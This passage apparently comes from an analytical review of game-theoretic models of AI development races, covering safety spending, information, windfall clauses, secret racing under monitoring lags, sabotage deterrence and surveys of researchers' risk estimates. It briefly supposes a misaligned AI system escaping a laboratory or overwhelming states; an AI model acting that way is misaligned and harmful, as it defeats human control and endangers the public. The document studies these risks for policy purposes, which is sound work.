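The 18% in the table is for teams that hardly mind losing. They still cut corners, partly to keep out a worse team, like the careful developer who races to stop a reckless one. If a weak team became more careful and lost as a result, it would lose to a still weaker team that takes more risks.

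All this assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-team version, in which a lead makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on a number *m*, called decisiveness. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance.

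Ignorance is still never more dangerous than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability. But public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are highly decisive, which means an *m* above 6 in the paper's main illustration. When luck matters more, two close rivals with public knowledge can both see that a little less safety won't decide the race, and both quickly become more careful. A team that cannot see its rival's capability has less reason to change. With public knowledge, teams can also see when they are far apart, and then they compete less.

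This weakens any general advice to keep AI laboratories uninformed about each other. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* criticizes simple two-player models on related grounds, attributing their race to cut safety to unrealistic assumptions. A likely cause is the abrupt jump from losing to winning, since keeping even the last bit of safety can then greatly reduce a racer's chance of winning. As far as we know, real AI development has no single finish line, so a model that includes some luck seems a better guide.

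Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. The episode shows that a state can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, since it mainly concerns how many missiles each side built.

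### The danger that each racer leaves out

In the models so far, a loser's carelessness harms nobody. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where it can do harm. If overall safety is the average of the winner's and the loser's, two ignorant teams (with *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 and no luck) each choose a safety of 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. Each team takes fewer precautions because they now do only half as much to make its own victory safe.

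This is consistent with the earlier finding that a second racer may stay out because of the danger it would add. In that case, the second racer's system added to a fixed danger from the first, whereas here the total danger stays the same if both teams keep their safety unchanged, and each team is responsible for a smaller part of it.

Gan's three laboratories face the same problem. When all three are racing, a laboratory that delays by a month loses 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win the prize, and 0.25% because it has to wait longer. The lower hazard raises its expected payoff by 2.75%, so it gains nothing overall.

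For the three laboratories together, the lower hazard is worth 8.25%, or 2.75% each. The 2.5 points that the slower laboratory loses go to its rivals, since somebody will win the prize anyway, so the group loses only the 0.25% from waiting. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a laboratory leaves out of its calculation.

Gan measures the effect by comparing the race with a common rule that sets the share of computing power each laboratory uses for capability research at the level best for all three. The takeoff period covers the same stretch of progress as in Gan's single-laboratory model.

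| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not reward speed, but each still ignores the others' losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
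| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is not a complete stop, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, this share is more than the laboratory's entire stock at the start.

Fast racing depends on both the prize for speed and each laboratory's failure to count all the hazard it adds (the externality). If the prize stopped rewarding speed, 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule would disappear. But if each laboratory already counted all the hazard it added, the prize would explain only 39% of the original difference. Each cause amplifies the other, so neither percentage alone describes the prize's effect.

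The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chooses the value of a head start to match that pace. The model then calculates how the laboratories would behave under other rules. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the gap between the two risks shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The model cannot be fitted if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because the laboratories would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize for arriving first. This is a serious limitation, since Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably replies that the model's figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. The model also cannot be fitted if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.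 The paper is a preprint, and its figures depend on the assumptions of one scenario.

The common rule is also best only for the laboratories. Everyone else has more to lose from a disaster and might want an even slower pace. But the model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which would favour a faster pace.

When laboratories are made to do more safety work, they respond by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. If all of them had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on capability research, it would be about 4%. Laboratories would also speed up if safety methods improved. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63%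 at the old pace, but only to 66% at the faster pace the laboratories would choose. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### More competitors, or fewer

In Gan's model, the risk rises as more laboratories race. Two laboratories use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% risk. Three use 50% and face a 75% risk. Four or five use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. With more rivals, each laboratory can take the prize from more competitors and takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes.

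Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They divide a fixed total of resources among more firms, whereas each new laboratory in Gan's comparison brings its own computing power. When the total is split among more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

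They also find that the expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it. Firms keep racing even when the payoff is negative, as in Tan's suicide region, where holding back protects nobody. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms would continue "because other firms are racing."

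The number of firms also determines whether more resources improve safety. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but they raise the risk when there are many. UChicago Harris reports Dziuda's suggestion that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, instead of only taxing or restricting resources.

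The rule that more racers mean more danger has two exceptions. In Armstrong's model, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *e* = 1, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already below 3%. At *e* = 0.1, five teams are safer once µ is above about 1.2, where the risk is still about 26%. This exception therefore matters mostly when losing is much less bad than disaster.

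Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds a more general exception. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player's restrictions are looser than some unknown limit, disaster strikes everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore sets the risk for all of them. Any player with tighter restrictions gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all the players end up with the same restrictions. How loose those restrictions can be depends only on the player who most wants to win.

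In this model, the pressure to loosen restrictions is usually greatest with two players. A player who loosens them more than the others raises the risk for everyone, including itself, by the same amount regardless of the group's size. But in a large group, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. If winning instead of losing safely is worth a tenth as much as avoiding disaster, the formula implies that the pressure is about a third lower with five players than with two. If winning is worth more than avoiding disaster, the pressure peaks at some number of players above two. Complete recklessness by every player is also always an equilibrium, because nobody gains from being careful once another player has stopped being careful.

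Polborn is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible. Whether a new competitor adds danger depends on how the risks combine. If each laboratory's system could separately cause a disaster, the dangers add up, and Gan finds that total risk then rises with the number of laboratories even in cases where each one slows down. If the most reckless laboratory determines the total risk, an extra laboratory that is no more reckless doesn't increase it. The first case seems more realistic for misaligned AI, since two laboratories with similar precautions can still make different mistakes.

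Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge, but a government could also help one team get far ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce as much safety as the government wants, because the favoured developer can be careful and still win. Armstrong's formula *s* = Δ/*e* gives the same result, since a team that is far enough ahead chooses complete safety. Making computing power cheaper for everybody can reduce safety if stronger systems take much more work to make safe.

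A large lead is safest when the laggard accepts it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between very hostile ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, likewise finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. A subsidy might therefore make a race between companies in one country safer, but it could make a race between hostile states more dangerous, and no government has the authority over those states to choose the winner.

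### Making speed less rewarding

Gan argues that open publication could slow a race as much as a common rule, because a laboratory cannot get ahead by making discoveries that its rivals receive at once. In the ideal version, every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability, and all of them build on the same frontier. Extra research by one laboratory then advances everyone's systems together, so it no longer improves that laboratory's chance of winning the prize.

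Publication also removes the externality. With three laboratories, each one's research moves the shared frontier a third as far as the research of all three combined. Each laboratory therefore adds a third of the extra hazard and a third of the benefit of earlier arrival, so it weighs the two in the same proportion as the group would. In the calibrated model, all three slow to the pace of the common rule.

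In practice, publication would fall short of this. A laboratory that delays publishing keeps a head start, and if it keeps some of its research private, it has a reason to hurry that part. Gan also leaves out that findings published at home reach foreign rivals. The model gives no reason for a laboratory to publish a valuable discovery, and a laboratory in a race would be strongly tempted to wait a few months.

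Publishing research might even be harmful if it made all the laboratories nearly equal but still let any of them gain an edge by cutting safety. This would resemble the most dangerous case in Armstrong's model, in which two evenly matched teams know each other's capabilities. Publishing only safety research avoids this problem but leaves the reward for speed in place. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more selective bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In that model, the pact is sometimes self-enforcing.

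Sharing the prize, as Tan suggests, also makes winning less important. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong's model.

The winner gives a share τ of its profits to agreed causes. Let *k* measure how much worse a company considers such a donation than keeping the money, on a scale where 0 is equally good and 1 is as bad as a disaster. The winner's prize falls from 1 to 1 − τ*k*. The *e* that determines how much safety the companies choose is multiplied by

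(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*k*).

In the two-team race with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, where everyone's capability is known, the risk is 52%. If the companies pledge half their profits and *k* is 0.2, *e* falls to 0.56 and the risk falls to 32%. The winner loses a tenth of the prize's value, but each company's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.44 because the winner is much more likely to survive. A pledge to give away all profits removes the reward for winning and leads to complete safety. Both companies would prefer this full pledge to a race without one if they had to choose before knowing who was ahead, as long as *k* is below 0.76.

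The companies are more willing to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous. In a milder race with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2, where the risk is 23%, they would accept a complete pledge only if *k* were below about 0.42.

A company that knows it is ahead may still want to sign, and it can get complete safety with a smaller pledge. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety of 0.4 because its rival is close behind. With *k* = 0.2, pledging 65% of the profits lets it choose complete safety and still win, which raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. But a leader so far ahead that it would be safe anyway gains nothing by signing. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign early would seldom want to withdraw later, although the winner would often want to give away less.

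The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no company risks giving up its profits while its rivals keep theirs, but any one company can block it by refusing to sign. Enforcement is a bigger problem, as it is for Tan's treaty. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Restraint alone and restraint together

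Without a common rule, one laboratory could still slow down by itself. Gan calculates what happens if one of the three adopts the common rule's pace and the other two respond in whatever way suits them best. They reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would lower the risk to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction. Smaller steps achieve a similar proportion.

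| Share for capability research | Risk if one laboratory adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In this model, a pause by one laboratory out of three lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so the objection that a lone pause accomplishes nothing is wrong here. Gan stresses how small this reduction is compared with that from the common rule, but it is over a quarter as large and would be an enormous benefit to everybody outside the race.

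A laboratory that slows down alone makes a disaster less likely but leaves itself worse off. We used Gan's formulas to compute expected payoffs, setting each laboratory's payoff when all three race to 1. If one laboratory alone slows to the common rule's pace, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its payoff falls to 0.8. Each rival's payoff rises to about 2.1. If all three follow the common rule, each gets 3.3.

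Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that acts first. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, a firm can sometimes gain by convincingly committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals then slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals also respond to a drastic slowdown, but not enough for the laboratory that slowed down to benefit, and in the baseline case they don't respond at all to a very small slowdown. Whether a company benefits from leading by example therefore depends on how strongly its rivals react, and neither model measures that from real companies' behaviour.

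These payoffs help explain why a company might race while asking for regulation. It would get 0.8 by stopping alone and 3.3 under a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support such rules for this reason, as well as out of concern for the public.

A promise to follow the common rule wouldn't be enough. If two laboratories kept to it and the third went back to spending half its computing power on capability research, the third would get about 4.7 instead of 3.3, while the risk of disaster would rise from 6% to about 39%. In Gan's model the others can't respond, because each laboratory chooses one share for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh instead let firms change pace during the race, so a firm that breaks an agreement has to consider how its rival will respond once it finds out.

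## Races in which each side can observe and respond to the other

Developers release new models every few months and can change pace after seeing what their rivals do. A developer deciding whether to speed up therefore has to consider whether the others would respond by speeding up too, and whether that possibility is reason enough to hold back.

### Repetition and the one-time breakthrough

Repetition can give the two grape growers a reason to wait. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a grower who picks early while the neighbour waits earns 70 instead of 60. Suppose they meet in the same market every year, and each plans to wait every year but to switch permanently to picking early if the other ever does. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. A grower who picks early first gains 10 that year but loses 20 in each later year, when both earn 40 instead of 60. Waiting is then the best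 reply if the market has more than a one-in-three chance of opening again each year.

The plan fails if both growers know that the market will close for good after ten years. Neither can later punish the other for picking early in the tenth year, so both will do it. Since they will do so whatever happens in the ninth year, nothing deters them from picking early in that year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

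A race to AGI also ends, although nobody knows when. Abraham and colleagues build this into a repeated version of their game for two countries. In each round, both countries choose a pace. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot game. With probability *p*, they play another round. Until AGI arrives, each country earns a return every round from ordinary AI progress. The return is *C* if both hold back, *D* if both race, and *F* for a country that races alone.

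Suppose both countries use a grim trigger. With *c* again the shared loss from racing and *g* the competitive gain from racing alone, mutual restraint is stable when

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement. Both countries then race until AGI arrives, so the country bears *c* and earns *D* instead of *C* until then. The right side is what it gains. Racing alone improves its chance of being first only if AGI arrives in the round when it breaks the agreement, before the rival has responded, so *g* counts with probability 1 − *p*. The country also earns *F* for that one round.

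If interim returns are the same at every pace, the condition simplifies to *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where *g* = 1.8 and *c* = 1, both countries race if there is only one round. If the game is repeated, restraint is stable as long as AGI has less than a 56% chance of arriving in any one round. At 10%, a country that breaks the agreement expects to gain 0.18 and lose 1. At 70%, it expects to gain 1.26, which is more than it loses, so restraint is no longer stable.

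Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when a breakthrough looks close. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of a breakthrough is the same in every round, but they accept that it may rise as knowledge grows. If both countries expect it to pass 56% in a particular round, they expect to race from then on, and the growers' backward reasoning can undo the agreement from the start. Uncertainty about when the breakthrough will come helps sustain restraint, because neither side can tell which round is the last safe one.

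Interim returns can make restraint more or less stable. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is unlikely enough in each round, restraint is stable whenever *C* is larger than *D*. But faster development probably brings better products and higher profits long before AGI, which would make *D* larger than *C*. Suppose racing adds 0.1 to a country's interim return in every round, whether or not the rival races. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI is between 11% and 50% a round. Below about 9%, both countries would rather both race than both hold back, because racing brings extra income.

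Another weakness of the grim trigger is that carrying out the threat raises the risk of disaster for everyone, including the country that does so. People outside the race therefore benefit from the threat only if no country ever carries it out. After a breach, both sides would usually do better by returning to restraint, and if each knows this, the threat is less credible.

Evolutionary models suggest that a big final prize weakens reciprocity even among players who don't plan ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but risks losing everything it has earned.

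When the income from each round matters more than the final prize, the safe developers and the copiers take over the population. When the prize matters far more, unsafe developers take over unless the risk is very high, and the copiers make no difference, probably because a developer who responds in the second round is already too far behind to win the prize.

Han and colleagues derive two risk thresholds for this second kind of race. If everyone ignores precautions, races finish *s* times as fast, so the developers as a group earn more by being safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer who races against a safe one takes the whole prize. In a population with equal numbers of each, the safe developers earn more only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between the two, the developers would all earn more if they were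 all safe, but they all become unsafe by copying the most successful among them.

The 33% figure is not a sensible estimate of acceptable risk. In this model, a developer loses only its winnings in a disaster, so *L* = 0. Han and colleagues also measure earnings per round, so finishing in two-thirds of the time counts as earning 50% more. That measure suits firms that start another race immediately. A one-time breakthrough yields its prize only once, so a group gains much less from reaching it sooner, and the boundary should be far lower.

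Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe behaviour spreads less when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence all developers through the well-connected few. This advice is more useful for a large industry than for a race among a handful of frontier laboratories. If the first disaster is irreversible, developers will also be unable to learn from it by copying those that survived.

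### Racing and pacing

In the RAND game, AGI arrives all at once and ends the race. Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no end point, in which two firms earn profits continuously and each can change its speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

A firm's capability is the sum of all its past progress, and the safety threshold advances at a constant speed *v* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, the hazard rate stays the same or rises as that firm moves further past it. If a firm stops, its existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. A firm can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing along the threshold at speed *v*.

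A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces that growth by β. Let α = 2, β = 1 and the pacing speed *v* = 1/2. Profits then grow at 0.5 if both firms pace and at 1 if both race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the real race, in which the hazard may rise. They find three regions.

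| Effective hazard | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *v*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this, both do better by racing. The upper cutoff, (1 − *v*)α, applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The firm can avoid the hazard by staying on the threshold for a while, but it then gives up growth of 1 in its own profits. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

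The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year, and a firm's own racing makes its profits grow by 20% a year. A young AI company might gain far more than that by racing, in which case the hazard would have to be much higher to deter it, at least while the fast growth lasted.

In the lowest region, both firms prefer racing and an agreement to slow down would make both worse off, so they face no dilemma. But Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm to everyone else, and the risk accumulates for as long as the race lasts. At a constant 4% a year, the probability of disaster is 33% after ten years and 86% after fifty. The firms accept this because they give little weight to distant profits. People who expect to be alive in fifty years, or care about those who will be, have no reason to discount the future so steeply, and they cannot rely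 on the firms to cooperate to protect them.

Cooperation between the firms can even increase the risk to the public. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms cooperate by taking turns to develop beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This equilibrium requires profits to grow faster than the discount rate and the hazard rate combined.

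In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone can lose. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where one firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If both race, the leader's payoff is 0.3448. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and both then race, its payoff falls to 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. By our calculation from the same formulas, the leader would get 0.370 if the rival joined it in pacing after catching up. Whether slowing down is a mistake therefore depends on what the rival will do later.

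A rival's present behaviour is weak evidence of whether it would keep racing after catching up. Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it has caught up, because a slow follower would make the leader less willing to wait. If the same holds for states, an American official who sees China racing to close the gap cannot conclude that China would keep racing once it had done so.

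Pacing also has to start early enough. If the firms are already far past the safety threshold, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even though both follow the pacing strategy. With a constant hazard of 9% a year and the discount rate from the example (30% a year on the ten-year scale), we calculate that two level firms would wait at most 15 months for safety to catch up.

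Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If *v* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a constant hazard of 0.4 moves from the racing-only region to the one where universal racing cannot last. Gan's laboratories, however, speed up when safety research improves. They have no risk-free pace to follow, so better safety mainly makes speed less risky for them. The choice between these results as a guide depends on whether anyone can identify a safe pace. Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know exactly where the threshold is, but no real laboratory does.

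If each firm can respond to everything the other has done so far, the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep them pacing whenever both prefer pacing to racing. This assumes the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. The result is more hopeful than RAND's because a firm that stops pacing gains only gradually, which gives its rival time to respond. If a lead of a few weeks could decide the outcome, the RAND game would be more accurate.

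### What the rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each side notices at once when the other speeds up. In practice, AI firms use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, during which a new model is hidden from the rival and earns nothing. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built when the rival finds out and starts racing too.

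They prove that pacing is possible in the middle region only if the lag is below a certain length. We can calculate this length for the earlier example by taking one unit of time as ten years and assuming the hazard is constant above the threshold.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | none |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% a year | 2.7 years |
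| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | any lag |

More dangerous technology needs less supervision, because a firm has less to gain by cheating. A faster race needs more supervision, because if every rate in the example were ten times higher, the lags would be a tenth as long, and the lag of 10.5 months would become about a month.

Detection matters in the RAND game for the same reason. If a country can race unnoticed for *n* rounds, it benefits from its head start if AGI arrives within those rounds. With equal interim returns, restraint therefore requires *c* > (1 − *pⁿ*)*g*. When *g* = 1.8 and *c* = 1, the agreement holds if detection takes up to seven rounds at a 10% chance of AGI each round, but only up to two rounds at a 30% chance.

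Firms may therefore want to reveal their internal progress to each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company to track what its unreleased models can do. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as a candidate. Short lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it, since mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag. The model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release. If a misaligned system could escape from a laboratory, secret racing would be less attractive to the cheater, but everyone else would face a risk they knew nothing about.

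A firm that stops also has to convince its rival that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in an earlier model, where stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing new technology, not from running it. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. When the delay in seeing this is long enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

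If time in the main example is measured in years, the discount rate is 10% and a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. When racing is this dangerous, even poor monitoring gives each firm a reason to stop, provided it is sure that its rival is rational.

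Suppose each firm fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the other firm, the paper's formulas imply that both firms race to disaster if each puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. These thresholds are low because racing is almost suicidal in the example, so even a small chance that the rival is rational justifies taking a large risk by stopping first.

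Better monitoring can also make matters worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. A moderately fast inspection system could therefore undermine an agreement that both sides would have kept without it. But this happens only in a narrow range of distrust, and it is a weak reason to oppose verification in general.

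Abraham and colleagues point to nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals recognised a common danger and held back. The convention is a discouraging precedent for verification, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

### The threat of sabotage

A country could also respond to a rival's racing by attacking the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives the example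 of cyberattacks on data centres, and suggests that states which expect such attacks may give up their bids for dominance.

An attack that might fail can still deter a country from racing, but only if a successful attack would leave that country worse off than if it had never raced. In RAND's one-shot prisoner's dilemma with *c* = 1, a country gets 7 from mutual restraint and 7.8 from racing alone. Suppose its rival finds out too late to join the race but can still attack, and a successful attack forces the racer back to the ordinary pace. If the attack does no other harm, the racer still gets 7 when it succeeds, so racing is worth more than restraint unless the attack is certain to succeed. If the attack also destroys equipment worth 2, racing stops being worthwhile once the attack has more than a 29% chance of success.

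The rival must also be willing to attack. It gets 4.2 if it does nothing and 7 if a successful attack restores the balance. An attack with an even chance of success is worth launching only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 1.4. When *c* is 3, that limit rises to 2.4. The threat is more believable when racing is more dangerous, but a nuclear-armed target could easily inflict losses above either limit.

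The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to strike. A state can usually tell when it has come under nuclear attack, but it would have to attack an AI project before the project succeeded, on uncertain evidence of how far along it was. Attacking too early would start a conflict over an ordinary data centre, and waiting too long might leave the state unable to attack. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty, but a government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its projects from them. Threats of sabotage may therefore lengthen the lags that make pacing hard.

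States could also use sabotage to get ahead. In Root's game between the United States and China, both countries carry out such attacks. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and superweapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. His result on repetition is a reminder that repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there are other equilibria. Cooperation becomes possible in his model when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

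Other RAND writers want to make the period before AGI less dangerous without threatening anyone's project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand AI-enabled aggression however fast AI develops. Resilience lowers *e*, because a country that can withstand its rival's success has less to lose by coming second. It offers much less protection against a misaligned system that could overwhelm both countries.

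Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability. Going faster could reduce the danger of war if that danger is greatest while neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, because it would shorten that period. But it would also leave less time for safety work, so a country would have to weigh a lower risk of war against a higher risk of misalignment.

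Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance. If two states were level in the race, and each was confident that the other was not about to win, they might never have reason to attack each other, however dangerous their systems became. MAIM could then keep the race level without slowing it, and the public would still face the risk of disaster.

### Waiting to learn

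In all these models, waiting helps because safety work continues in the meantime. A state that waits can also learn whether its own system is safe enough to use. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, as a model of a dynamic race to implement a risky technology, where waiting allows further learning.

A hypothetical example shows why learning matters. A state has a system that is equally likely to be sound, with a 2% risk of disaster, or flawed, with a 38% risk. If *L* = 3, deploying now is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. After a year of testing, the state will know which kind it has. It will then deploy the system if it is sound, which is worth 0.92, and abandon it if it is flawed, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.46, more than twice as much as deploying now, even if the tests don't make the system safer.

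Suppose the state has a rival with the same system and the same choice, and let *e* = 0.8. If both wait, they deploy only a sound system and each has an even chance of being first, which is worth about 0.26 to each. If one deploys while the other waits, the one that deploys gets 0.2 and the one that waits gets −0.44. If both deploy at once, each again has an even chance of being first and gets −0.12. This is a coordination game, but each state should wait only if it thinks the chance of the other deploying immediately is below about 17%. A state that can see its rival is still testing therefore has reason to finish its own tests.

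The tests are worth waiting for only because the state will abandon the system if they show it is flawed. If the state would deploy a flawed system anyway, it would get the same 0.2 by waiting, but a year later. The example also assumes that a year of testing gives a clear answer that both states accept.

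## Uncertain and conflicting estimates of the risk

The models so far take the probability of disaster as given. Developers and governments can't estimate it from the frequency of past disasters of this kind, so they have to rely on people's judgments. Many published estimates come from surveys of AI researchers.

### What researchers say

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential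 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey. The mean therefore rose by only about two points. The median doubled, but a small shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10% because people tend to choose round numbers.

The answers vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces figures from a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of researchers gave estimates of 1% or less and another quarter gave estimates of 25% or more.

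An older survey shows a similar split. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013, which asked them to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as people. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 18%, but it ranged from 6% among members of a Greek AI association to 24% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence. AI changed greatly in the following decade, but the mean in the 2024 survey was still about 18%. The samples and questions differ, but this is some reason to doubt that the answers closely follow the evidence.

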